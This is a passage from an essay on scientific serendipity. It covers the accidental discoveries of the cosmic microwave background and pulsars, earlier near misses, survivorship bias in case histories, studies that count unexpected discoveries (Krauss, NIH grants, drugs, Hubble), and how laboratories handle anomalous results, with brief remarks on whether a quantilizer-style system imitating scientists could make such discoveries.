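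Radio engineers express noise as the temperature, in kelvins (K) above absolute zero, of a resistor that would emit the same amount. With the antenna pointing straight up, Wilson expected 3.3 K, with 2.3 K from the atmosphere and 1 K from the antenna walls and the ground. The first record showed about 7.5 K. In his later memoir, *Two astronomical discoveries*, Wilson calls this a qualitative difference, because the antenna should have been colder than the helium-cooled reference but was hotter. A mistake about the reference could not explain it. The reference could not be colder than the liquid helium around it, at 4.2 K, so it could only have been warmer than assumed, and then the antenna would have been warmer too.

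The excess noise also interfered with the halo experiment, so Penzias and Wilson could not ignore it indefinitely and checked the possible causes one by one. Atmospheric noise increases toward the horizon, where the antenna points through more air, and the increase they measured was consistent with their value of 2.3 K overhead. New York City was in view, but pointing the horn at it produced nothing unusual. The Milky Way should have contributed about 0.02 K in the emptiest part of the sky, and any larger contribution would have varied with direction.

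The remaining possible source of the noise was the antenna itself. A pair of pigeons had been roosting in the horn and coated part of it with droppings. Penzias and Wilson removed the pigeons, cleaned the metal, put aluminium tape over the riveted joints and took apart the narrow throat of the horn, but this made only a minor difference. By then almost a year had passed, because they had wanted to finish their brightness measurements before disturbing anything. The delay ruled out two more causes. A source in the solar system would have changed position in the sky, and charged particles left around the Earth by a nuclear explosion in 1962 would have thinned out. Finally, they moved a small transmitter around the antenna to check that it was not picking up radiation from the ground.

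*A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s* (Penzias and Wilson, 1965) reports an antenna temperature of 6.7 K. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 K and the antenna and ground for 0.9 K, which left an excess of 3.5 ± 1.0 K. The 1 K margin is the sum of the largest errors they thought possible from each source, so the excess was more secure than an ordinary statistical error of 1 K would suggest.

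Penzias and Wilson learned what the noise was after Penzias mentioned it to Bernard Burke, a radio astronomer at MIT, during a telephone call about something else. Burke had heard from a friend about a talk by the Princeton physicist James Peebles. Peebles worked with Robert Dicke, who thought the universe had passed through a hot, dense phase and that radiation from it might still be detectable. Two of their colleagues, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson, were already building a receiver to look for it. The two groups published side by side, and *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (1965), by Dicke's group, gave the cosmological explanation. Penzias and Wilson left cosmology out of their letter because they had not worked on it and thought the measurement might hold up even if the theory did not. Wilson preferred the rival steady-state theory. He realised that the world was taking the big bang seriously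 when his father brought him a copy of The New York Times with the antenna on the front page.

Roll and Wilkinson finished their measurement in December 1965 and got 3.0 ± 0.5 K. They knew by then what to expect, but they had designed their receiver to look for the radiation, so their search would probably have found it within a year or so even if Penzias had never spoken to Burke about the accidental detection at Bell Laboratories.

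Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with the physicist George Gamow, had predicted the cosmic microwave background in the late 1940s, calculating that space should now have a temperature of about 5 K. Kragh's *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) notes that the Princeton group did not know of this prediction in early 1965. *The Diffuse Light of the Universe* (2017) says it is quite wrong to credit Gamow himself with the connection to the big bang, as people often do.

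The first measurement was made even earlier, in about 1940, by the astronomer Andrew McKellar. He studied cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen whose molecules absorb starlight at slightly different wavelengths depending on how fast they rotate. By comparing the strengths of these absorption lines, he worked out that something was keeping the molecules at 2.3 K. *Nearly forgotten results in development of physical cosmology* (2025) also gives values of 2.7, 2.1 and 0.8 K from his analysis of cyanogen and a related molecule. Wright reports in *A Century of Cosmology* that the spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg thought the 2.3 K figure had only "a very restricted meaning".

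The British astronomer Fred Hoyle, a founder of the steady-state theory, even used McKellar's measurement as an argument against the big bang, though it could have supported the theory. He objected that a hot early universe would have left space much warmer than McKellar had found. Wright points out that Hoyle ignored Alpher and Herman's published calculation, which was compatible with McKellar's temperature.

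Radio engineers and astronomers also recorded the signal. In 1955 Émile Le Roux surveyed the sky at a wavelength of 33 centimetres and found 3 ± 2 K from every direction. *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, a review of the field, calls this almost certainly a detection. In 1957 Tigran Shmaonov, a graduate student at the Pulkovo Observatory near Leningrad, reported 4 ± 3 K using a horn antenna. *Cosmology* (2026) recounts that he looked carefully for sources of noise and emphasized that the radiation did not change with direction or time. He published in a journal about instruments, and few people cited him.

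Researchers at Bell Laboratories had also detected the signal without recognising it. In 1959 a team there tested a receiver that was about 3 K noisier than it should have been. They made the figures add up by attributing 2 K to radiation from the ground, which should have contributed less than 0.1 K, and some more to the amplifier, whose makers were unhappy about this. In 1961 Edward Ohm added up the noise from every part of the receiver on the 20-foot horn and got 18.9 K, but he measured 22.2 ± 2.2 K. He concluded that the true value lay where the two estimates overlapped. Wilson may also have come close to finding the signal as a student, when he added 2.8 K to his thesis data on the Milky Way to make them fit an earlier survey better.

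In 1964 the Soviet theorists Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov worked out that the cosmic microwave background should be detectable. They looked for evidence in Ohm's paper and concluded from it that the temperature of space was close to zero. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) attributes this conclusion to a mistranslation that led them to think Ohm's excess came from the atmosphere. According to *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007), Yakov Zel'dovich read the same paper and argued that space must be colder than 1 K, which he took as evidence against a hot early universe.

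Some of these measurements were too uncertain to show an obvious anomaly. Le Roux's and Shmaonov's values are both less than two standard errors from zero. Ohm's unexplained 3.3 K was smaller than its combined uncertainty of about 3.7 K, so he was right not to make much of it. If the three errors are independent and statistical, averaging the results in 1961 would have given about 3.3 ± 1.5 K, which is suggestive but not convincing. McKellar's 2.3 K and Alpher and Herman's 5 K were also in print by then, so a reader who put all five numbers together would have had good reason to build a better receiver.

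### Pulsars

A pulsar is a collapsed star with roughly the mass of the Sun and a radius of about 15 kilometres. It spins rapidly and sends out radio waves that reach the Earth as regular pulses. Bell and Hewish found the first one at Cambridge while they were looking for quasars, which are very bright, distant objects. Radio waves from a compact source such as a quasar flicker more than waves from a broader source as they cross the gas streaming out from the Sun. Hewish designed a telescope to use this effect, and Bell joined him as a PhD student in 1965.

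Bell spent two years helping to build the telescope, which had 2,048 aerials spread over 1.8 hectares, then ran it and read the results by hand. Bell Burnell (2009), writing under her married name, recalls in *Reflections on the Discovery of Pulsars* that it produced 32 metres of paper chart a day and 128 metres for each complete scan of the sky. She collected 5.8 kilometres of chart in six months, though the slides from another of her talks give 5.3 kilometres. Reading charts was ordinary student work, but the telescope was less ordinary because it could follow changes as short as a tenth of a second, which few earlier observations had done.

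Six or eight weeks after the survey began in July 1967, Bell noticed what she called "a bit of scruff". It took up about half a centimetre of the 128-metre scan. Bell Burnell (1979), in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, writes that it didn't quite look like either a flickering source or interference from human equipment. She realised that she had seen it before, from the same patch of sky. It appeared at night, when gas from the Sun should cause little flickering.

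Bell and Hewish decided to run the chart paper faster as the source passed overhead, to spread the signal out. From late October Bell went to the observatory every day to do this, but for weeks she recorded only receiver noise. One day she went to a lecture instead, and the ordinary chart showed that the scruff had returned while she was away. She finally recorded it at the faster speed on 28 November, according to the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*. The scruff was a series of evenly spaced pulses, about one and a third seconds apart.

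Hewish first thought that people were making the signal, which Bell Burnell still considers a sensible response. But it kept sidereal time, returning about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do. Few people other than astronomers would follow that schedule. The group considered radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues then detected the pulses with another telescope and receiver, which ruled out an equipment fault. Another colleague, John Pilkington, measured how much later the pulses arrived at lower radio frequencies. Thin gas in space causes this delay, and its size placed the source well outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

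They also had to consider that the signal might come from another civilization, and nicknamed the source LGM-1, for "little green men". A transmitter on a planet would move towards and away from the Earth as the planet orbited its star, so the spacing of the pulses would change. Hewish looked for this change and found only the effect of the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell was catching up on routine charts when she saw scruff in a different part of the sky. She went out in the early hours to record it. The cold was interfering with the receiver, but she got it to work properly for five minutes, which happened to be when the source was in view. The new source pulsed every 1.2 seconds. Two civilizations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth in the same way at the same time, and she soon found a third source and a fourth.

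In *Jocelyn Bell Burnell Pulsar Pioneer*, Bell Burnell explained to Sky & Telescope that the source had to be small because the pulses were so short, and massive because they were so regular. Hewish, Bell and three colleagues published in Nature on 24 February 1968, based on a total of three hours of observation. In a passage quoted in Astronomy's *Feb. 24, 1968* (2026), they suggested that the source was an oscillating white dwarf or neutron star. It was a neutron star, but the pulses came from its rotation, so the team, like Röntgen, had found a real effect and explained it partly wrongly.

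Bell Burnell credits the discovery partly to her familiarity with the telescope, her looking at all the data, and a student's freedom to follow up oddities. She also thinks it helped that she knew less astrophysics than Hewish, because she did not see why the signal had to be artificial. Her experience adds to Kuhn's account of anomalies. She needed precise expectations about her charts to see that the scruff was odd, but firm expectations about stars might have led her to dismiss it.

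Others had observed pulsars before Bell Burnell did, and some told her afterwards. In 1957 a member of the public who was a professional pilot looked through a large telescope in Texas and reported that a star in the Crab Nebula was blinking. The astronomer in charge, Elliott Moore, could not see the blinking and suggested that the air was making the star twinkle. The star was a pulsar that flashes 30 times a second, too fast for many people to see. Sue Simkin noticed the same flicker while taking the star's spectrum in 1965. She knew she could see light flicker at that rate because the mains electricity had run at 30 cycles a second where she grew up.

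In the mid-1960s, an observer in Europe working at night on a radio survey detected a pulsar but mistook its signal for a fault in his pen recorder, which had been malfunctioning. When the pen began to sweep rhythmically across the paper, he thumped the recorder. The pulsar moved out of the telescope's view at that moment, so the pen returned to normal and he went home.

### The near misses compared

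The table separates measurements that people published before the discovery from stories they told after it.

| Observer | What they recorded | What happened next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Crookes, before 1895 | X-rays: fogged photographic plates | He did not identify the cause | Second-hand report in Kuhn |
| Arthur Goodspeed, 1890 | X-rays: a shadowy image of coins | He complained to the supplier and filed it | Popular history |
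| Andrew McKellar, about 1940 | Microwave background: 2.3 K from cyanogen | No theory yet gave the figure a meaning | Published measurement |
| Émile Le Roux, 1955 | Microwave background: 3 ± 2 K | Nobody realised its significance | Published measurement |
| Tigran Shmaonov, 1957 | Microwave background: 4 ± 3 K | Few people cited it | Thesis and published measurement |
| Bell Laboratories team, 1959 | Microwave background: about 3 K of extra noise | They assigned it to the antenna and amplifier | Published measurement |
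| Edward Ohm, 1961 | Microwave background: 3.3 K of extra noise | It was within his errors | Published measurement |
| Robert Wilson, 1963 | Perhaps the microwave background: 2.8 K added to thesis data | He treated it as an adjustment | Published analysis, reinterpreted in his memoir |
| Visitor to Elliott Moore's telescope, 1957 | Crab pulsar: a blinking star | Moore suggested twinkling | Told afterwards |
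| Sue Simkin, 1965 | Crab pulsar: a flicker | A colleague insisted there could be none | Told afterwards |
| Observer on a European survey, mid-1960s | Another pulsar: a rhythmic pen | He thumped the recorder | Told afterwards, with no log entry |
| Charles Schisler, US Air Force, 1967–68 | Fourteen radio sources, ten or eleven of them pulsars | His superiors missed the point, and he could not publish | Told afterwards |
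| X-ray observers, shortly before the discovery | Crab pulsar: pulses in their data | They did not analyse the data in a way that revealed them | Later analysis of the recording |

The near misses with the microwave background are by far the best documented, because engineers had to account for noise and recorded their calculations. The evidence of near misses with pulsars is mostly people's memories. Bell Burnell tried to include only cases where somebody saw pulses, but she is not sure that Schisler did. People who recall a near miss also know what was later discovered, and may remember a flicker as clearer than it was.

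In most of these cases the observer had a plausible everyday explanation: the pen recorder really had been misbehaving, and stars do normally twinkle. Ohm had no practical reason to investigate his 3.3 K, since the satellite receiver worked. Penzias and Wilson did, because the same few degrees would have ruined their next experiment. This suggests that recognizing an anomaly depends partly on whether it interferes with the observer's work, as well as on how observant they are.

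### What remembered successes leave out

Case histories can show that a discovery was within reach of ordinary practice. Röntgen's tube was a standard type, several groups had recorded the microwave background in the decade before its discovery, and a visitor at a public observing night could see a pulsar by eye. The follow-up was also ordinary, since physicists often move a screen, tape a joint or speed up a chart recorder. A system that copied them would sometimes do the same, but it would also need good instruments and the less common persistence to continue through weeks of blank charts. An imitator of the average radio astronomer in 1963 would have had no cold load and would have subtracted the microwave background along with other noise.

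The histories cannot show how often scientists recognise a valuable anomaly when they meet one. A rate calculated from the near misses before each discovery can be badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 valuable anomalies, and five laboratories meet each of them in turn until one recognises it. If each laboratory has a one in twenty chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. About 23 anomalies become discoveries, and the histories omit the other 77.

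A historian who found every near miss that preceded those 23 discoveries would count about 43. The estimated recognition rate would then be 23 in 66 encounters, or roughly one in three, although the true rate is one in twenty. If people had forgotten half of the near misses, the estimate would rise to about one in two. Both estimates omit the 77 anomalies that nobody recognised. These account for another 385 failures, which no one recounts because no one knows there was anything to miss.

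After a celebrated discovery, people search their notebooks and memories for signs that they came close, and some of what they find is probably not real. Well-known discoveries may therefore collect more near misses than obscure ones. Nobody can tell from the histories alone how far this offsets the near misses that were lost.

Case histories also rarely include false leads. Penzias and Wilson had good reason to suspect a dirty antenna, and most people who spend months on unexplained noise presumably find a fault in their equipment. Without those cases, it is impossible to say how much time a laboratory would waste if it followed every anomaly as persistently as Bell followed the scruff.

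Old data offer a partial remedy, because a recording preserves a signal even if nobody noticed it. Fabian (2009), in *Serendipity in Astronomy*, gives the example of the X-ray observations of the Crab Nebula. Another example is the arcs of light around clusters of galaxies, which are distorted images of more distant galaxies. Astronomers discovered the arcs in the 1980s, but they are visible in images published earlier. Fabian asks how many other important discoveries are in someone's archive, and some astronomers now use machines to look. Searching for a known kind of signal is much easier than searching for an unknown one, but people do not always do even that. After Bell and Hewish announced the first pulsars, nobody went back through the charts from the survey with the faulty pen.

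## How often major discoveries begin by accident

Several researchers have counted how often findings were unexpected, rather than rely on anecdotes. Their figures range from about 6 per cent for drugs on the market to 70 per cent for papers from US health research. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### Famous discoveries and highly cited papers

Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works at the London School of Economics, made the broadest count. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss examined over 750 major discoveries and found a report of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) explains how to assemble such a sample. Krauss started with all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, then added 228 others from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or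 discoveries across all fields, for a total of 761 without duplicates.

Krauss included every discovery that met these rules, so the figure does not depend on which accidents people remember as good stories, though it does depend on the taste of prize committees and the writers of popular books. The figure also covers purely theoretical work, such as the Nash equilibrium in game theory. About 6 per cent of the 761 discoveries involved no observation, so an odd laboratory result could not have started them.

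The figure is lower for highly cited papers. The periodical *Current Contents* used to run a feature called Citation Classics, in which scientists recalled how they came to write a highly cited paper. By 1996 it had published 205 commentaries on papers among the 400 most cited, and 17 of these commentaries (8.3 per cent) mention some kind of serendipity. However, many highly cited papers describe useful laboratory methods, which scientists can develop without discovering anything surprising about nature.

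### Telescopes

Astronomers report far more surprises. In *WTF?*, a talk about discovering the unexpected, Ray Norris of Western Sydney University compared the Hubble Space Telescope's goals with its ten leading discoveries, as chosen by *National Geographic*. One of the ten, a better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding, came from the telescope's key projects. Two other key projects did not make the list. Astronomers had planned another four of the discoveries, but not as key projects. Norris classes the remaining five as totally unexpected, including dark energy, the only one of the ten to win a Nobel Prize.

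A discovery counts as "unexpected" here if it was missing from the plans for the telescope, so it need not have been an accident. One of the five is the collision of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 with Jupiter, which nobody could have planned for before Hubble's launch in 1990, but astronomers knew the comet was coming and pointed the telescope at Jupiter on purpose. The deep fields, very long exposures of small patches of sky, were also deliberate. Dark energy is a better example of an accidental discovery, because the astronomers who discovered it were trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up.

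Norris also cites a 2009 tally by the astronomer Ron Ekers, who classed ten of 17 major astronomical discoveries as serendipitous and seven as predicted. Astronomy may well have more accidental discoveries than other fields, because astronomers can't arrange experiments on stars and often just look at the sky in a new way. However, both samples are tiny, and a magazine's top ten is likely to favour surprises.

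### Drugs

*Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) draws on three books and one article on the history of drugs to identify 84 drugs whose discovery involved a chance event that somebody recognised and used. They make up 5.8 per cent of the 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market. Thirty-one of the discoveries began with a laboratory incident. The other 53 drugs proved useful in patients for something other than their original purpose, like the antihistamine Dramamine, which a trial participant found to help with travel sickness.

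Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues then added 263 chemical relatives of these drugs, which raised the share to 24.1 per cent. This figure is much less reliable. The additions include 21 relatives of penicillin, many of which chemists produced by deliberately modifying the molecule. The researchers identified relatives by similar structure and use, without checking each drug's history, so they list adrenaline, a human hormone, as a derivative of the plant compound ephedrine. The anticoagulant dicoumarol appears twice under different spellings, once as an accidental discovery and once as a derivative of warfarin.

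Even the 5.8 per cent could be too high or too low. Two of the four sources have serendipity in their titles, so they were likely to emphasise accidents. The 84 drugs include imatinib, which chemists designed to block a particular protein in leukaemia cells and which would be on the market without any later surprise. The figure could be too low because four sources cannot cover every drug and, as Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues point out, researchers may leave accidents out of their accounts. Walpole's definition would put the share below 2.2 per cent, because it excludes unplanned routes to something people already wanted, and all 53 clinical cases and many of the laboratory ones were of that kind.

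### Research grants and the papers they produce

Vannevar Bush argued in 1945 that medical progress often comes from "remote and unexpected sources". Officials have since repeated the argument when politicians wanted to tie research money to particular diseases. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence in the records of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research.

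The NIH assigns categories, such as a disease or an area of research, to each grant but not to the resulting papers. Aslan and colleagues trained a program to categorize the papers, then looked for categories that those papers' grants did not have. They covered 90,962 grants from 2008 to 2016 and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. These pairs included 715,961 different papers, because some papers acknowledge several grants.

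In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that its grant lacked. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers merged similar ones into 32 clusters. This reduced the figure to 58 per cent. Only 13 per cent of papers had no category in common with their grant, or 11 per cent when the researchers used the clusters.

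These results depend on how accurately the program assigned categories. Aslan and colleagues trained 11 algorithms on 90 per cent of the grant abstracts and tested them on the rest, comparing the results with the NIH's own categories. The best algorithm weighted each word by how often it appeared in an abstract and how rare it was in the others, then learned a boundary between the abstracts in each category and the rest. It scored 80 per cent on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of categories two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. If the NIH chose diabetes and obesity and the program chose diabetes and nutrition, the score would be about 33 per cent.

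A program that works on grant abstracts might still fail on papers. To check this, two experts used the International Classification of Diseases to classify by hand the abstracts of 40 disease-related grants and one paper from each, in scrambled order. They could classify both abstracts in 38 of the pairs. The program had found an unexpected disease in 19 of these, and the experts agreed in 18 cases. In the 19 pairs where the program had found none, the experts found an unexpected disease in four. This suggests that the program missed more unexpected diseases than it falsely reported, but with only 19 pairs in each group, the true rate of agreement could easily be well above or below 18 in 19.

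Any category the program assigns wrongly looks unexpected, so its errors inflate the result. Aslan and colleagues estimated this effect by randomly removing unexpected categories at the program's error rate for each category. The average over 100 repetitions was 66 per cent, or 55 per cent with the clusters, so errors explain only a small part of the finding.

They then used regressions to see which grants had more unexpected results, allowing for a grant's size, its number of categories, its starting year, the institute that paid for it, and how long the paper took to appear. If Bush was right, targeted and applied research should stay closer to its subject. The evidence on this is mixed:

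- **Targeted grants.** The NIH sometimes invites applications on a narrow topic and sets money aside for them. Papers from these grants were more likely to have an unexpected category, by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points depending on the model.
- **Disease-oriented grants.** The unexpected share of a paper's categories was 3 to 4 points lower in the main models, but there was little difference in whether a paper had any unexpected category at all.
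- **Clinical grants.** In the main models, papers were 2 to 3 points more likely to have an unexpected category, but the unexpected share was 1 to 2 points lower.

All of these effects are small, and the regressions do not show what caused them. The NIH may, for example, use targeted calls for unusual projects that ordinary peer review would reject. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that only untargeted research can produce something outside its plan.

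Unexpected categories were also about as common in the most cited papers as in the rest. When Aslan and colleagues kept only the top 10, 5 or 1 per cent of papers by citations, their main results changed by at most 1.4 per cent. The measure picks up something that is normal in medical research and does not distinguish the breakthroughs.

### Why the figures differ

| Sample | What counted as unexpected | Share |
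|---|---|---|
| Over 750 major discoveries (Krauss) | A report of a serendipitous moment | About 17% |
| 205 Citation Classics commentaries | The author mentions some kind of serendipity | 8.3% |
| 17 astronomical discoveries (Ekers) | Serendipitous rather than predicted | 59% |
| Ten leading Hubble discoveries (Norris) | Missing from the plans for the telescope | 50% |
| 1,437 marketed drugs (Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues) | A chance event helped in finding the drug | 5.8% |
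| The same drugs, with chemical relatives | A chance event helped in finding the drug or a similar one | 24.1% |
| 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a paper (Aslan and colleagues) | At least one category that the grant lacked | 70%, or 58% with clusters |

The 70 per cent figure is based on unexpected research categories, which don't always indicate accidents. If a researcher with a grant to study diabetes published a paper on kidney damage in diabetic patients, the program would find an unexpected category. But every diabetes specialist knows that the disease can damage the kidneys, and the researcher may have planned to study this all along. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks unexpected in the text may not have surprised anyone. The measure can also miss real accidents. If Fleming had held a grant to study staphylococcus, the program might have placed both the grant and his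 penicillin paper under infectious disease and found nothing unexpected.

Scientists also leave accidents out of their papers. In the Citation Classics sample, 17 authors mentioned serendipity when they looked back, but only five of the original papers explained the accident or gave enough hints to infer it. A count based on the papers alone would have given 2.4 per cent instead of 8.3. Fleming described his accident in print, but Röntgen's paper started with the finished demonstration. Krauss's 2024 study took its data mainly from the original papers, which works well for identifying the instruments used but would miss many accidents. Later recollections tend to overstate the role of accidents, because a lucky accident makes a good story.

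Krauss's estimate that one in six major discoveries began by accident is the best available, because it uses the broadest sample and fairly strict criteria. The true share could be twice as high if many accidents went unreported, but most major discoveries would still have begun with something the discoverer was looking for.

Like the case histories, these figures do not show how likely an odd result is to lead to a discovery. About 127 of Krauss's discoveries, or one in six, began with a serendipitous moment. That share would be the same whether scientists had followed up a thousand anomalies or ten million to make those 127 discoveries.

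### Whether new tools explain the accidents

Krauss thinks luck gets too much credit. *Predictable serendipity* argues that the typical accidental discovery comes soon after someone first uses a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made it too. For instance, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed a planet around another star. In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book-length version of the argument, Krauss writes that the odds of such a discovery are zero before the tool exists. The average time between a new tool and a major discovery fell from 30 years in the nineteenth century to 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half, and 6 most recently.

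The discoveries of the cosmic microwave background and pulsars fit this argument well. Penzias and Wilson's equipment and Bell's telescope were both unusual for their time, and the Princeton group would probably have found the background radiation soon anyway. In both cases, luck greatly affected who made the discovery and in which month, but had much less effect on whether anyone would make it that decade.

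X-rays fit this explanation less well, although Krauss uses them as an example. Röntgen used a standard type of tube, similar to those physicists had been using since the 1870s. If those tubes had been producing X-rays all that time, as Kuhn argued, the tool made the discovery possible but does not explain why it took twenty years. Penicillin fits even less well. Fleming used ordinary culture plates, and reports that moulds hold back bacteria went back half a century.

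Krauss finds that every paper reporting a major discovery relied on a new method or tool, whether or not an accident was involved. If that is true, new tools cannot explain why one discovery in six was accidental and the rest were not. The category is also so broad in the 2024 study, covering statistics and mathematics along with microscopes and particle accelerators, that it would be hard to find any modern discovery that did not use one.

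The shrinking gap between tools and discoveries is weaker evidence than it seems, because when scientists invent tools more often, the newest tool in any laboratory will tend to be more recent, even if it had no special part in the discovery. Thirty years is also a long time to describe as "shortly after".

Krauss started from successful discoveries and looked back for the tools behind them. A better test would be to list all the new instruments from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and count how often each led to an unexpected finding compared with older instruments in use at the same time. It would also have to include people who had the right instrument and missed the discovery. The near misses with the microwave background are mixed evidence. Ohm lacked Penzias and Wilson's cold load, which supports Krauss, but the 1959 team at Bell Laboratories measured the excess noise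 and explained it away.

Krauss's argument is defensible if it means that a new tool often makes a discovery possible, and sometimes makes it likely that somebody will soon come across it. Someone still has to recognise the anomaly, which can take decades, as it did with X-rays.

### Instruments that nobody has built

Even this weaker version is a problem for conservative sampling. A system that drew its actions from the practice of naturalists in the 1580s, before the microscope, could have gone on for centuries without seeing a bacterium. Better recognition would not have helped, because no bacteria would have been visible. If the next breakthroughs need instruments that do not exist yet, a system that only repeats what scientists have done will miss them.

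Scientists regularly build instruments. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, counts 149 methods and tools among the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28 per cent. Krauss also examined the ten tools that contributed most to later prizes, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR, a way of copying DNA. Their inventors were generally trying to overcome a limitation of an existing tool. For example, Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because biochemists had trouble separating proteins with existing centrifuges.

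Most of these inventors were not yet prominent, and three of the ten tools came out of PhD work. Six cost less than 1,000 dollars to develop at 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence spent about 25 dollars on the first working particle accelerator in 1929, the equivalent of 467 dollars now. A base distribution that includes how graduate students respond to frustrating equipment would therefore include the first steps towards some important instruments.

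This reply works only if the system copies how scientists respond to their situation. A list of past experiments contains only past instruments. A model that predicts what a good scientist would do next, given the available equipment and its faults, will sometimes predict building something new. As new tools appear, it will also predict using them, so the range of what it can discover will grow.

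The ten cases are still a sample biased towards success, because they are among the most successful tools in the history of science. For each, there must be many cheap improvements that nobody remembers. The prices cover only first versions and leave out years of salaries. Lawrence's later accelerators cost about a hundred times as much as the first. Some instruments never had a cheap version at all. To detect gravitational waves in 2015, physicists needed detectors thousands of kilometres apart that could measure a change in length of one ten-thousandth of a proton's width. A system that picks single actions from a distribution might suggest a better mirror, but to produce those detectors it would have to pick the right next step many times in a row, for decades.

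A quantilizer also needs a way to score an instrument before it exists. A short-sighted score gives no credit to the early stages of building one. Scoring an instrument by its planned results would be better, but in Norris's tally only one of Hubble's ten leading discoveries was a key project. The astronomers who approved the telescope set goals hard enough to require a very good one, which was then also good enough for work they did not need to foresee, such as the discovery of dark energy.

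## How scientists notice and treat results that do not fit

Counts of discoveries leave out the odd results that scientists dropped, but someone who watches scientists at work can count those too. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, as he describes in *How scientists think*. He interviewed the researchers, read their drafts and recorded their weekly meetings, where one presented recent results and the others asked questions. He found the recordings more reliable than interviews or notebooks because the scientists often could not remember how they had reached an idea.

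### What happens to a surprise in the laboratory

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), including Dunbar, analysed 12 such meetings. The meetings came from three laboratories that studied how genes work in bacteria, parasites and viruses, including HIV. The laboratories' researchers reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 (53 per cent) contradicted their predictions, or about 19 per meeting.

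When a result agreed with the prediction, the researchers usually went on to their next planned experiment, but when it did not, they tried to explain it. They first attributed 196 of the 223 anomalies to a fault in the method, such as the wrong incubation temperature. For the other 27, they considered existing theories or changed their own. Follow-up experiments then showed which anomalies persisted.

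| Stage | Results left | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the prediction | 223 | 194 results agreed with it |
| Followed up in further experiments | 154 | The researchers did not follow up 69 |
| Appeared again | 84 | 70 did not recur |
| Received a theoretical explanation | 51 | The researchers still blamed the method for 33 |

The researchers gave a theoretical explanation for 12 per cent of anomalies when they first saw them. One in three of the anomalies they followed up recurred, and they gave a theoretical explanation for 61 per cent of those.

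The researchers' initial distrust of unexpected results was reasonable. A molecular biology experiment has many steps that can go wrong, and they told Dunbar they knew how often this happens. Of the 154 anomalies they checked, 70 did not recur. If they had changed their theories every time a result looked wrong, they would have changed them almost 20 times per meeting, often because of a bad reagent. They also built checks into their experiments, such as a sample whose correct result they already knew. If that sample gives the wrong result, the method is probably at fault.

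Distrusting results can also hinder discovery. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a thesis by Dunbar's student Lisa Baker, describes an experiment by Michael Gorman in which people had to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and hearing whether they fitted. Gorman told some of them that the answers might contain errors, although none did. Those he had also told to try to disprove their own ideas then found the rule less often. They blamed error for answers that contradicted their guesses, and spent time checking answers that were correct. The molecular biologists largely avoided this problem because they treated "it's probably the method" as a reason to repeat the experiment, which they did for 69 per cent of the anomalies.

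Fugelsang and colleagues did not establish whether the 51 theoretical explanations were right, and few can have been breakthroughs. A recurring result can still be an artefact, because a contaminated reagent will produce the same wrong result every time. Nobody knows what the 69 abandoned anomalies would have led to. Researchers also choose what to present at a meeting, so the figures leave out any results they had already discarded in the lab.

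### Repetition and belief

Fugelsang and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with 32 students. Each student read about a red pill and then saw the records of 40 patients, one at a time, showing whether the patient had taken the red pill or a blue one and whether the patient was happy. In some versions the red pill was an antidepressant, which could plausibly improve mood. In others it stopped the growth of bacteria with no direct link to mood, or its ingredients were unknown. In some sets of records, happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill than with the blue one, and in others it was 30 points more common. After every ten patients, the students rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused the happiness.

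The difference between a student's ratings for strong and weak data shows how much the data mattered to them. This difference averaged 2.03 points when the theory was plausible, 1.67 when the ingredients were unknown and 1.27 when the theory was implausible. For the implausible theory, it grew as the students saw more patients. After 40 patients, the theory's plausibility no longer had a statistically significant effect on how much weight the students gave the data, but with only 32 students, a modest effect could have remained.

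Some of this discounting was sensible, since a doctor who concluded from ten patients that an antibiotic cures sadness would usually be wrong. But the students needed more evidence to accept that an implausible drug worked than to accept that a plausible one did little. Many serendipitous discoveries resemble the implausible drug that works, because they involve an effect where nobody expected one.

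### How laboratories talk about surprises

Baker studied four meetings of a well-known immunology laboratory and came to a more favourable view of scientists. Baker divided the talk into passages of reasoning and classified them by aim. Of the 179 passages that either built theory from an unexpected result or tried to explain one away, 18 (10 per cent) tried to explain it away. For expected results, 9 of 42 passages (21 per cent) did so. The group also paid far more attention to unexpected results, with 176 questions and comments about them and 23 about expected ones.

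Baker's result does not necessarily contradict Fugelsang and colleagues' finding that scientists first blame the method for 88 per cent of anomalies. Fugelsang and colleagues counted the first explanation of each result, while Baker counted every passage. If a researcher blames the incubator in one sentence and the group then spends half an hour discussing what the result would mean if it were real, the Fugelsang count records distrust and the Baker count records mostly theory. The laboratories probably differed too.

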